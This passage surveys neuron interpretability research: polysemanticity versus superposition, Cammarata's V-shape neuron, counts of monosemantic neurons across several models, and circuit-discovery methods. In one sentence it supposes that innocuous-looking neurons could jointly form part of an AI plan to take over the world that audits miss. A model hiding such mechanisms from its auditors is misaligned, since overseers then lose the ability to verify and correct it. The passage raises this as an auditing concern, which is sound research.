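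### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron's response to two things does not show that its layer represents more features than it has neurons, because there are several other explanations.

The features may not line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative, and it represents cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both, even though the layer has as many neurons as features. Because the two directions are perpendicular, a later layer can still read each feature exactly, even when both are present.

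Features may also not correspond to directions. A single neuron could have an activation of 1 for a cat and 3 for a car, and later neurons could separate the two with a few ReLUs. If x is the neuron's activation, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) equals 1 when x is 1, and 0 when x is 0 or 3, so it detects only the cat. This is a nonlinear representation, in which the size of the activation determines which feature it represents.

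A third possibility is a compositional code, where the network identifies an object by a combination of active neurons. Three on/off neurons can number eight objects in binary. If cats are 101 and cars are 100, the first neuron is on for both only because of how the objects are numbered. But the neurons in a compositional code can also stand for real attributes. If they represent "pointed", "furry" and "metallic", cats are (1, 1, 0) and cars are (1, 0, 1), and the first neuron responds to both because both are pointed.

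Finally, the overlap can be an accident of training. According to *Features*, an online chapter on how networks represent concepts, polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, a neuron's random initial weights might make it respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training might then strengthen both responses without ever separating them.

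The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Adding neurons might help if the network has too few for its features, but wouldn't necessarily help if the cause is chance. If the neuron represents a real attribute that cats and cars share, the researcher only needs a better description of it.

### The V shape

Cammarata now thinks the last of these is true of 4e:55. The newsletter thezvi quotes his account of how he changed his mind. He opened the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondered what one thing it might show. Within seconds he saw that it was a V. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and a car's front seen at an angle also comes to a point.

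The idea also fits inputs other than cats and cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a snail's shell or the face of a Dobermann.

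Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, inhibition here must mean that round shapes lower the sum before the nonlinearity. This is a fact about the neuron's input weights, but the neuron does not pass on a separate signal for roundness.

Some of these examples are more informative than others. A fox looks like a cat, and a bullet train looks somewhat like a car, so a neuron for cats and cars might well respond to both. Pool tables and flames are better evidence because they resemble neither cats nor cars. The Dobermann is harder to interpret because it has a long, narrow muzzle, which the label "pointed" would not obviously exclude. Its outline may be too rounded from the front, but one would want to measure that before counting the Dobermann as evidence for the V shape.

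高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, explains the whiskers as a result of feature visualization taking shortcuts. The network's training set contained many photographs of cats and dogs, so fur and whiskers appear in the synthetic images, and researchers then mistake them for what the neuron detects. Cammarata and his colleagues therefore adjusted the method so that the synthetic image follows the activations that real images produce, and they studied what most inhibits the neuron as well as what most activates it.

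This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Synthetic images can be very unlike photographs, and a detail that matters in one may matter little in the other. Still, the method changes pixels in whatever way raises the activation. If whiskers keep appearing, it is probably because earlier neurons that respond to whiskers feed into 4e:55, directly or indirectly, with positive weights. The neuron could then respond to signs of a cat as well as to V shapes.

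Cammarata has since moved towards this view. 高 quotes him as saying at first that the neuron does not recognise cats or cars at all. He revised the essay on 30 October, and according to HeadTopics it now says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature underlying both.

The revision makes the claim more believable but also weaker. Under the original version, a cardboard V should activate the neuron about as much as an equally sharp cat's face, while under the revised version the face may activate it much more. The V shape still explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but it no longer fully describes what activates it. A full description would also have to cover the cat legs reported in 2020, which the V shape alone doesn't single out, since many things besides a pair of legs can form a V.

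Simple drawings could settle much of this. If drawn Vs without fur, eyes or chrome activated 4e:55 strongly, and did so less as the tip became rounder, the case for the V shape would be much stronger than it is now. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in a similar way, using synthetic curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair studied single units of an image classifier as a physiologist would study neurons in a brain. They found that many units were selective for how an object's boundary curves, wherever the object was in the image, so a neuron that detects V shapes would not be strange in such a network.

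### The cars among the dogs

The case that gave superposition its name also has a new explanation. Cammarata argues that the supposed dog neurons detect a pose. According to 高, they respond to an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs dominated the synthetic images because the training data contain far more dogs than cars. The team used AI agents to trace the circuit and remove parts of it, and found that the car signal passes through these pose neurons and then continues to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. According to a passage of the essay that thezvi quotes, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons of this general kind.

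Cammarata's best argument is his report that no later neuron recovers the car signal by reading a particular combination of unrelated neurons. Such a neuron should exist if the signal were stored across that combination to save space. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is more convincing than giving a group of images a new name, because the hidden-storage hypothesis predicted a specific connection and someone looked for it.

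He also changed InceptionV1's architecture, which he blames for overloading its later layers, and compared versions trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, for example, where a large one has several for specific cars. If networks combined unrelated things when they had too few neurons, the smaller versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures. The result supports Cammarata's view, though someone still has to judge whether a broad category is a real one.

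These results less clearly count against superposition in the usual sense, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Cammarata uses the word more narrowly, to mean that a network short of neurons starts to group unrelated things because they don't interfere. In the earlier example with neurons for "pointed", "furry" and "metallic", three neurons can distinguish more than three kinds of object, and the directions for cats and cars overlap. This is superposition if the features are the objects, but not if they are the attributes, because then there are only three features for three neurons. Showing that a grouping makes sense therefore refutes the idea that the network grouped unrelated things, but doesn't necessarily rule out overlapping directions.

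### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many mixed neurons respond to things that share no property as simple as a V. Cammarata explains these neurons mainly by recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, as training continues, comes to detect related patterns, which can lead to further ones. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

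Each step is easy to understand, since "diy" contains the letters "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But one step depends on spelling and the other on meaning, and the first and last patterns share neither.

高 illustrates the same idea with images. A neuron might start by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, then extend to other yellow things along one path and to round things along another. It might also come to respond to the dogs that run through the flower field, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the network had mixed them at random.

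Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote on neurons in a model of images and text. He had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and he reports that they spread into neighbouring territory.

Recursive generalization and superposition both predict neurons that respond to several kinds of input, but they differ on which kinds go together. Under superposition as Cammarata describes it, many groupings would have been almost equally good, so we can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from knowing one. If a neuron instead develops new meanings from existing ones, as in recursive generalization, the others should be closely related to the one we know, so a researcher knows where to look for them.

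One could test this by training several networks separately. If things share a neuron because they are related, the same kinds of pairing should recur across networks more often than chance, whereas arbitrary packing should produce new pairings each time.

Cammarata also warns that some apparent mixtures are mistakes by the observer. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on strings in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali led to "pr" as well.

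Base64 is particularly good evidence because its rules are fixed. Any lowercase word that begins with "pr" begins with "cHJ" when encoded from its first letter, so the person decoding it can't choose the result they hope for. Translation allows more choice, because a Bengali word often has several English equivalents, and one of them may happen to start with "pr".

In another case, the error came from the tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have functions unrelated to the ship, but Cammarata found that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text as context.

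### How loose is "one meaning"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK, he objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The objection is a good one against a strict version of the one-feature claim. But Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and he allows for small related offshoots. A neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" could therefore have one main job in this sense, even though no single feature covers everything that activates it. He and Nanda could agree on everything that activates such a neuron and still disagree about whether to call it polysemantic.

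Cammarata says his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together. He doesn't think this question matters much for interpretability, and cares more about why things share a neuron. In another passage that thezvi quotes, he recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar.

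Tigges and four co-authors, including Cammarata, published the closest thing to a reply on 10 November. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. They accept that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. They also write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their results do not show that every neuron means one thing. They largely concede Nanda's point about definitions, but maintain that neurons are worth studying directly.

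Nanda has another worry that a better definition would not remove. According to Hindustan Times, he is concerned that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. The description "pointed objects" might be correct without revealing this.

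### When is a common property a discovery?

The label "V shape" isn't very informative if all we know is that it fits both cats and cars. It becomes informative when we can also use it to predict which other images will activate the neuron and which will not.

Broad labels fit many photographs that don't activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one photograph in 1,000. Half of all photographs contain a V somewhere, including every one that activates the neuron. The label "contains a V" then covers every case, but only 0.2% of the photographs it fits activate the neuron. Now suppose that 4% of photographs show a cat's face or a car's front, and that these include 80% of the photographs that activate the neuron. The label "cat's face or car's front" misses a fifth of the cases, but 2% of the photographs it fits activate the neuron, which is ten times the share for "contains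 a V".

The numbers are invented, but they show what Cammarata's label has to achieve. A V of a particular size, sharpness and position might be far rarer than a V of any kind and predict the neuron's activation well, whereas "something pointed" would probably predict it poorly. The more exact the description of the V has to be, the more important it is to fix it before looking at new images. Otherwise, someone can adjust it to fit each exception, for example by deciding that the Dobermann is too round and the pool table is sharp enough.

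Splitting a neuron into several meanings has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a property they share. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of AI agents to break a language model neuron's activations into small components of meaning, cluster these into distinct groups, and refine the explanation of each group against the neuron's activations. The results correlate much better with the neuron's activations than explanations written in a single pass. But several descriptions can usually fit a set of examples better than one, even if the examples share a property. The better fit shows that the single description was inadequate, but a better single description might still exist.

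We can also look for the common property in the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" to the output both times, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention John.

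This is a discovery in a stronger sense than the V shape, because we can check it against the neuron's output weights without relying on anyone's impression of the two prompts. It also shows that a neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs and simple from its output. Whether the neuron has one feature depends on whether "the next word is John" counts as a property of the input. It can, since the network has to work it out from the input, but it is unlike anything a reader would find by comparing the two texts.

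A comparable check for 4e:55 would be to trace the weights that feed into it. If the neuron combines slanted edges that meet at a point, and these account for most of its response to both cats and cars, the V shape is part of how it works. If most of its input comes from separate detectors for cat faces and car fronts, the V shape could be a coincidence, or it could be why training joined the two, even though it no longer contributes much to the response.

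"Do it yourself" raises a different problem, because Cammarata doesn't claim that it shares a visible property with "iy". The two share a history, but that doesn't make them one feature. The word "muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse", which explains the word but doesn't make muscles a kind of mouse. Similarly, the neuron's history can explain why it responds to "do it yourself", but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" wouldn't have predicted that response.

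Chains of resemblance can also connect nearly any two concepts. If every concept has 20 close neighbours, four steps from rapeseed flowers can lead to as many as 160,000 concepts. A plausible story told afterwards is therefore weak evidence of recursive generalization. Saved checkpoints are much better evidence because they show whether the neuron responded to "iy" first, "diy" next and the full phrase last. Closely spaced checkpoints help because neurons can take on a role and lose it between two distant ones, as Wilam's study of a code model suggests.

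A well-documented history explains only why the patterns share a neuron. Suppressing the neuron to stop a model from writing about home repairs may also affect how the model handles unrelated words containing "iy", so for that purpose the neuron has two features. Knowing that the second pattern grew out of the first greatly helps someone looking for the neuron's other effects. An audit has to decide whether to count such patterns as one feature or two before it can report how many neurons have a single meaning.

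## How many neurons have one main meaning?

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found good labels for about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the company's 2019 language model. In 2026, Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job. Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL and now puts the share there at about 70%, Hindustan Times reports, so the change of model explains only a little of the gap. Most of it comes from what the researchers counted as success and how far down each neuron's activation range they looked.

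### The 2023 labels and their score

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read a few excerpts that strongly activated it, with each token's activation shown beside the token, and wrote a short label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the label and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

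The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0. Squaring the score gives the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the predictions explain, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half. Of the 307,200 labels, 5,203 (about 1.7%) scored above 0.7.

This was the project's most generous measure, as Cammarata points out. Half of the test excerpts were chosen for high activity in the neuron, and half were random. With random excerpts alone, the share above 0.7 fell to about 0.2%. A rare meaning may not come up in random text, and the simulator then has to predict small fluctuations that no short label could cover.

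The score does not count meanings, so the 1.7% can include neurons with more than one. Suppose that, in a text of 1,000 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 at ten mentions of Canada and at ten mentions of cheese, and zero everywhere else. Given the label "Canada", a perfect simulator predicts the first ten activations and misses the other ten. The correlation is 0.70, so a label for half of what the neuron responds to reaches the threshold, and the label "Canada or cheese" would score 1.

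A neuron with a single meaning can also score poorly. If it is active on the token after each mention of Canada, but the simulator predicts activation on the name itself, the predicted and actual activations never fall on the same token. The score is then about zero, even though the label has the right topic.

When strong activations are rare and the simulator makes no mistakes of its own, the score of a label that covers only one of a neuron's meanings is given by a simple ratio:

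score² ≈ squared activation on inputs that fit the label / total squared activation

If Canada accounts for 90% of the squared activation, the label "Canada" can score up to 0.95. So with a perfect label and a perfect simulator, any neuron whose main meaning accounts for at least half of the total would have passed the 2023 test. Either nearly all of GPT-2 XL's neurons were more mixed than that, or the labels and the simulator often failed. Labels from human contractors also scored poorly, but they were tested with the same simulator, so their scores don't show which explanation is correct.

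A second result from 2023 did not depend on a simulator. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. This low score is harder to attribute to the tools used. But the neurons of a one-layer model have no earlier neurons to build on, so they may be a poor guide to neurons in the middle of a model with 48 or 64 layers.

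### The audits of 2026

Cammarata got the new GPT-2 XL figure by using modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The rise comes from a different method and criterion, since the weights are the same as in 2023. For example, the imaginary neuron that is active just after each mention of Canada would fail the simulation test, but anyone who read its examples would agree that it has one main meaning. thezvi also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

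From an audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls the audit preliminary. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the last group would contain between 65,000 and 130,000 of them.

Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds only to tax law and its negative pole only to birdsong. The audit would count two successes, but the neuron as a whole would contradict the claim that each neuron has one feature. Even if every neuron in the model were like this, 90% of poles could still have one main meaning. The problem hardly arises in GPT-2 XL, because its neurons are not gated and their activations never fall below about −0.17. The 70% therefore refers to neurons and the 90% to poles,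 so the difference between them is not evidence of progress from one model to the next.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number is rough. He included it because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he names several things that would change it, including a neuron's depth in the network and how many weak activations one counts. In sets he examined more closely, the figure for strong activations was closer to 97%, though the samples were small. But there he counted every neuron that was not an arbitrary mixture, including those that grew by recursive generalization, so Nanda's objection that the definition is too loose applies even more strongly to this figure.

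Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and tried to make the judgement depend less on whether texts look alike to a reader. For a given strong activation of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped activations with similar traces and called each group a mode. Activations on texts about different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the network processes those texts in a similar way.

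They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Although Colorado and tornadoes are different things, the neuron still counts as having one main meaning as long as the tornado mode has little influence on the model's output. This criterion is sensible for learning what a neuron usually contributes, but it suits a safety audit less well, since the auditor could be looking for a rare mode.

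They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than the one in 2023 because it requires only a yes or no for each passage.

A description can also be much too broad and still reach high accuracy of this kind. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. The judge correctly picks 95 of the 100 but also wrongly picks 495 in which the neuron doesn't fire, so only about one in six of its positive answers is correct.

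Tigges and colleagues ran a more demanding test that resembles the 2023 simulation. They removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a simulator had predicted from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This measure has an advantage over correlation because it gives more weight to errors that do more harm to the model's predictions. But it covers only strong activations, whereas half of the excerpts in 2023 were random.

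The agents could even write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but not that it identifies everything that does. For example, a text about Canada can very strongly activate a neuron that responds to both Canada and cheese.

Shone and Dunlap report that in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once. This suggests that mixed neurons rarely cause confusion within a single prediction. But the figure excludes a neuron that contributes "Canada" in one text and "cheese" in the next, but never both at once, so almost any number of neurons could still have several meanings across different texts.

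### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Researchers usually try to find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of the language model Google released in 2018. They gathered a neuron's most activating sentences separately from several collections of text, including Wikipedia and books. The sentences from one collection often shared an obvious pattern, but the same neuron's top sentences from another collection could share a different, equally obvious one. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label they gave the neuron.

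This can happen because a list of top examples is a small and unusual selection. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of a collection's 100 mentions of Canada, and 8 on each of its 10,000 mentions of cheese. The 100 strongest examples are all about Canada, yet cheese accounts for 99% of the neuron's strong activations and 98% of the sum of their squares. In another collection that never mentions Canada, all of the top examples would be about cheese.

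Weaker activations bring in other meanings, but also vaguer ones. Cammarata says that they tend to add related things rather than make a neuron unreadable. The weak activations of the Trump neuron include MAGA hats and people close to Trump, and those of the Titanic neuron include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. One person could count the Titanic neuron as having one meaning and another as having three.

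Researchers don't agree on how to define a strong activation. One might count the top 1% of tokens, and another every token that reaches at least half of the neuron's maximum. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, and the ship comes up once in 100,000 tokens, the top 1% contains a thousand tokens for each mention, nearly all of them weak activations. The second rule might pick out the mentions and little else. Cammarata would rather follow each neuron's own range than apply one standard to all of them. He is probably right when the goal is to understand a particular neuron, but a percentage for a whole model needs a common rule, because otherwise it depends on who does the counting.

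### A sorting test

Shabalin and Piotrowski directly compared a neuron's strongest activations with its wider range. They used a sorting test that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. In each trial, the judge receives ten excerpts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates one of the two. It has to decide which unit the last excerpt activates, and guessing would be right half the time. Each excerpt is a window of up to 40 tokens around the point of peak activation, and they ran 500 trials for every combination of settings.

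They ran it in two versions. One used each unit's ten strongest excerpts. For the other, they sorted all of a unit's stored excerpts by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one excerpt at random from each group. The units were the poles of neurons in Gemma 3 4B and, for comparison, the learned features of transcoders, which are networks trained as sparse substitutes for an MLP layer.

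The judge did about as well on neuron poles as on transcoder features when given the strongest excerpts, but noticeably worse on the poles when given excerpts from across the range. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that individual neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activation, but that their top activations can be as monosemantic as those of learned features.

The comparison is fair to both kinds of unit because it uses the same judge, text source and sampling rules for each. But the test measures how easily the judge can tell two units apart, and a neuron with two meanings can score well on it. If Canada and cheese each make up half of the neuron's excerpts, the chance that ten random ones include both is 99.8%, and the judge will then find a match for the extra excerpt whichever topic it has.

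A rare meaning also lowers the score only slightly. If it makes up 5% of the excerpts, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has it. The judge has to guess only when the extra excerpt has that meaning and the ten do not, which happens in 3% of trials, so accuracy falls by about 1.5 percentage points. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that a neuron's examples are recognizable than that they have a single meaning. A noticeable drop suggests that the excerpts vary a good deal in meaning, or that many have no clear meaning.

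To look for separate meanings within a neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked 50 random neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, they took up to 4,096 strongly activating contexts and grouped them by which other neurons in the layer were active at the same time. The judge then had to sort excerpts between two groups from the same neuron. They found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent groups, so the vagueness of weak activations probably doesn't fully explain the drop in the sorting test.

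They also give an example in which this matters for a prediction. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 rather than one dedicated to red. Their activations for red form a separate group from their unrelated activations. A researcher who knew only each neuron's main meaning would have trouble explaining why the model produced the right colour.

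### From one label to several

If a neuron's examples fall into several groups, it makes sense to label each group. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) do this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. PRISM samples texts from a wider part of a neuron's activation range than the top few examples, groups texts with similar content, and has a language model describe each group. For example, PRISM showed that feature 3,815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, previously labeled as monosemantic, responds to several concepts.

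The illusion found in BERT also appears here, in the model that Bills and colleagues labelled. A neat label can therefore be wrong about how many meanings a neuron has, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

Grouping methods are also biased toward finding several meanings. An algorithm that has to make five groups will make five even when all the texts are about Canada, perhaps one for hockey and one for Quebec. PRISM therefore scores how much a neuron's descriptions differ from one another. NeuronScope also describes a neuron group by group, so it has the same problem.

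*DUNE* (2026) illustrates how much the number of parts can depend on the method. It divides each of three neurons in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, into subunits.

| neuron | responds to | label score of the whole neuron | subunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | web styling, conversational prose | 0.64 | 24 |
| 331 | chemical, biological and software-related passages | 0.79 | 19 |
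| 543 | mathematical notation, everyday prose | 0.93 | 24 |

Neuron 543's label scored very well in an automated test, even though it covers two different topics, mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron also has as many subunits as neuron 139, whose label scored much worse. So neither the score nor the number of subunits reliably shows how many meanings a neuron has. The subunits that *DUNE* examines are still useful because they show narrower patterns, such as music releases, cell biology and sports scores, which are easier to inspect than the whole neuron.

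### How much of the range does the model need?

One could defend focusing on strong activations by arguing that weak ones hardly matter. A neuron that responds strongly to Canada and faintly to cheese would then have one meaning for practical purposes.

Tigges and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. At every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations among the neurons of the experts the router had chosen, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by just 2.9%.

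Still, the average neuron is among the survivors on 7.8% of the tokens that reach its expert, or 780 of every 10,000. A label based on ten or twenty top excerpts from a huge collection covers only a tiny part of these surviving activations, which are the ones the model needs.

The share also seems to be higher in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families, though only by a factor of 1.4 in IBM's Granite.

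The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not touch. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the figure rose to 12%.

These shares are much larger than the range in the sorting test. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a pole as active only when it is among the strongest in its layer, with cut-offs between the top 32 and the top 128. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 poles, so at a cut-off of 64 the average pole is active on about 0.3% of tokens. Even their version "across the range" therefore covers only activations near the top of the range. They can work with so few neurons partly because they train a correction to the layer's output that makes up for much of what they removed. Without such a correction, the smaller activations evidently matter, at least taken together.

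The smaller activations may have the same meaning as the strong ones. For example, a neuron that is needed on a fifth of all tokens might respond only to formal writing, in varying degrees. The measurements by inneratom-ai therefore do not refute the estimate that 90% of poles have one main meaning, but they show that estimates based on a neuron's strongest activations leave a large part of its activity unexamined. A labelling study by inneratom-ai that would test the 90% estimate directly is still to come.

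Neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to look selective because their strongest activations fall on few different tokens, but researchers usually measure this only on the tokens that the router sends to the neuron's expert. If an expert receives mostly computer code, all of its neurons will seem to specialize in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting of tokens rather than from the neurons. Nobody has yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, so the result may be different there.

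The studies vary in so many respects at once that no two of their figures differ for a single reason:

| study | model | unit counted | range sampled | criterion for "one" | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | BERT | neuron | strongest sentences in each of several collections | same pattern in every collection | pattern can change with the collection |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | strongest and random excerpts | one label accounts for about half the variance | 1.7% of 307,200 |
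| Kopf and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | wider than the top few examples | groups of texts have similar descriptions | neuron with a monosemantic label has several concepts |
| *DUNE*, 2026 | Gemma 3 270M | neuron | passages that activate the neuron or its subunits | one recurring pattern | three mixed neurons, with 19 to 24 subunits each |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | not reported | one main meaning | about 70% of 500 |
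| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | pole | varies with the threshold for weak activations | one main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90%; 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not understood |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | pole | ten strongest excerpts, or ten from across the stored range | judge can tell the unit from another | similar to learned features at the top, worse across the range |
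| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | neuron | mainly strong activations of either sign | one mode, or one with nearly all the causal effect | a majority |

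## Does one neuron carry out one mechanism?

Estimates of how many neurons have one main meaning are mostly about what activates a neuron, or its input role. The claim that a neuron carries out one mechanism is also about its output role, or how its activation affects the rest of the network.

A neuron with one meaning can serve several mechanisms, because the effect of its output depends on the later layers. The neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, w_out, to the running vector. Suppose that in two different texts this adds 3 to the input sum of a later ReLU neuron. In the first text, the sum would otherwise have been −5, so it rises to −2 and the later neuron's activation stays at zero. In the second, the sum would have been 1, so the activation rises from 1 to 4. The earlier neuron therefore contributes to the later neuron's mechanism only in the second text.

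The two roles can also need quite different descriptions. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. One of the most important neurons was L23/N8079. According to its automatic label, it is active on the word "is" in text about state capitals. By changing its activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the questions, which shows that the neuron makes the model name a capital. All 50 questions were about capitals, so the result doesn't show whether the neuron does anything else.

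### A search that doesn't start from a task

Researchers usually choose a task and then look for the neurons behind it, so they can easily miss other tasks that the same neurons serve. Shilov and colleagues instead ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million varied prompts and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together.

They began by estimating how much each neuron mattered to each prediction. For a neuron with activation h, the attribution score is

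|h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

where p is the probability of the model's favourite next token. The derivative measures how quickly log p changes when h changes slightly. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a derivative of 0.5 has a score of 2. To score highly, a neuron has to be active and the prediction has to be sensitive to its output, so the score reflects both roles.

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. They then built a graph linking any two neurons that were kept for the same prompts more often than expected by chance, by at least eight standard deviations. Raw counts would have favoured neurons that were kept for many prompts. For example, out of 10,000 prompts, two neurons that are each kept for 1,000 will coincide about 100 times by chance, give or take 10, whereas two that are each kept for 100 will coincide about once.

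The researchers then divided the neurons into groups they call communities, using the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected parts of a graph. A resolution setting controls how large the groups are, and the researchers pooled the results from six values of it. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Neurons that matter on the same prompts may still have nothing to do with each other, so each group had to pass three tests on new prompts. All three set some activations to zero and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using KL divergence:

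- Necessity: removing the group must change the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: keeping only the group and the always-on neurons, out of all the MLP neurons in the same layers, must preserve the prediction, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons must change the prediction, again by at least 0.7. Otherwise any group would pass the sufficiency test on a prompt where the layers hardly matter.

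If the model was originally certain of one token, a KL divergence of d means that the token's probability has fallen to e^(−d). This is about 50% for a divergence of 0.7 and 82% for 0.2.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

L14:11888 belongs to a group of six neurons, each in a different layer. The other five are L2:5664, L5:3846, L8:13390, L12:14182 and L13:3604. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts that end in the article "an", which they chose without checking whether the group had passed its tests on them.

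Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original top prediction averaged 0.57 before the removal and changed by an average of 0.42. For example, the intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the researchers kept only the six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median KL divergence was only 0.053.

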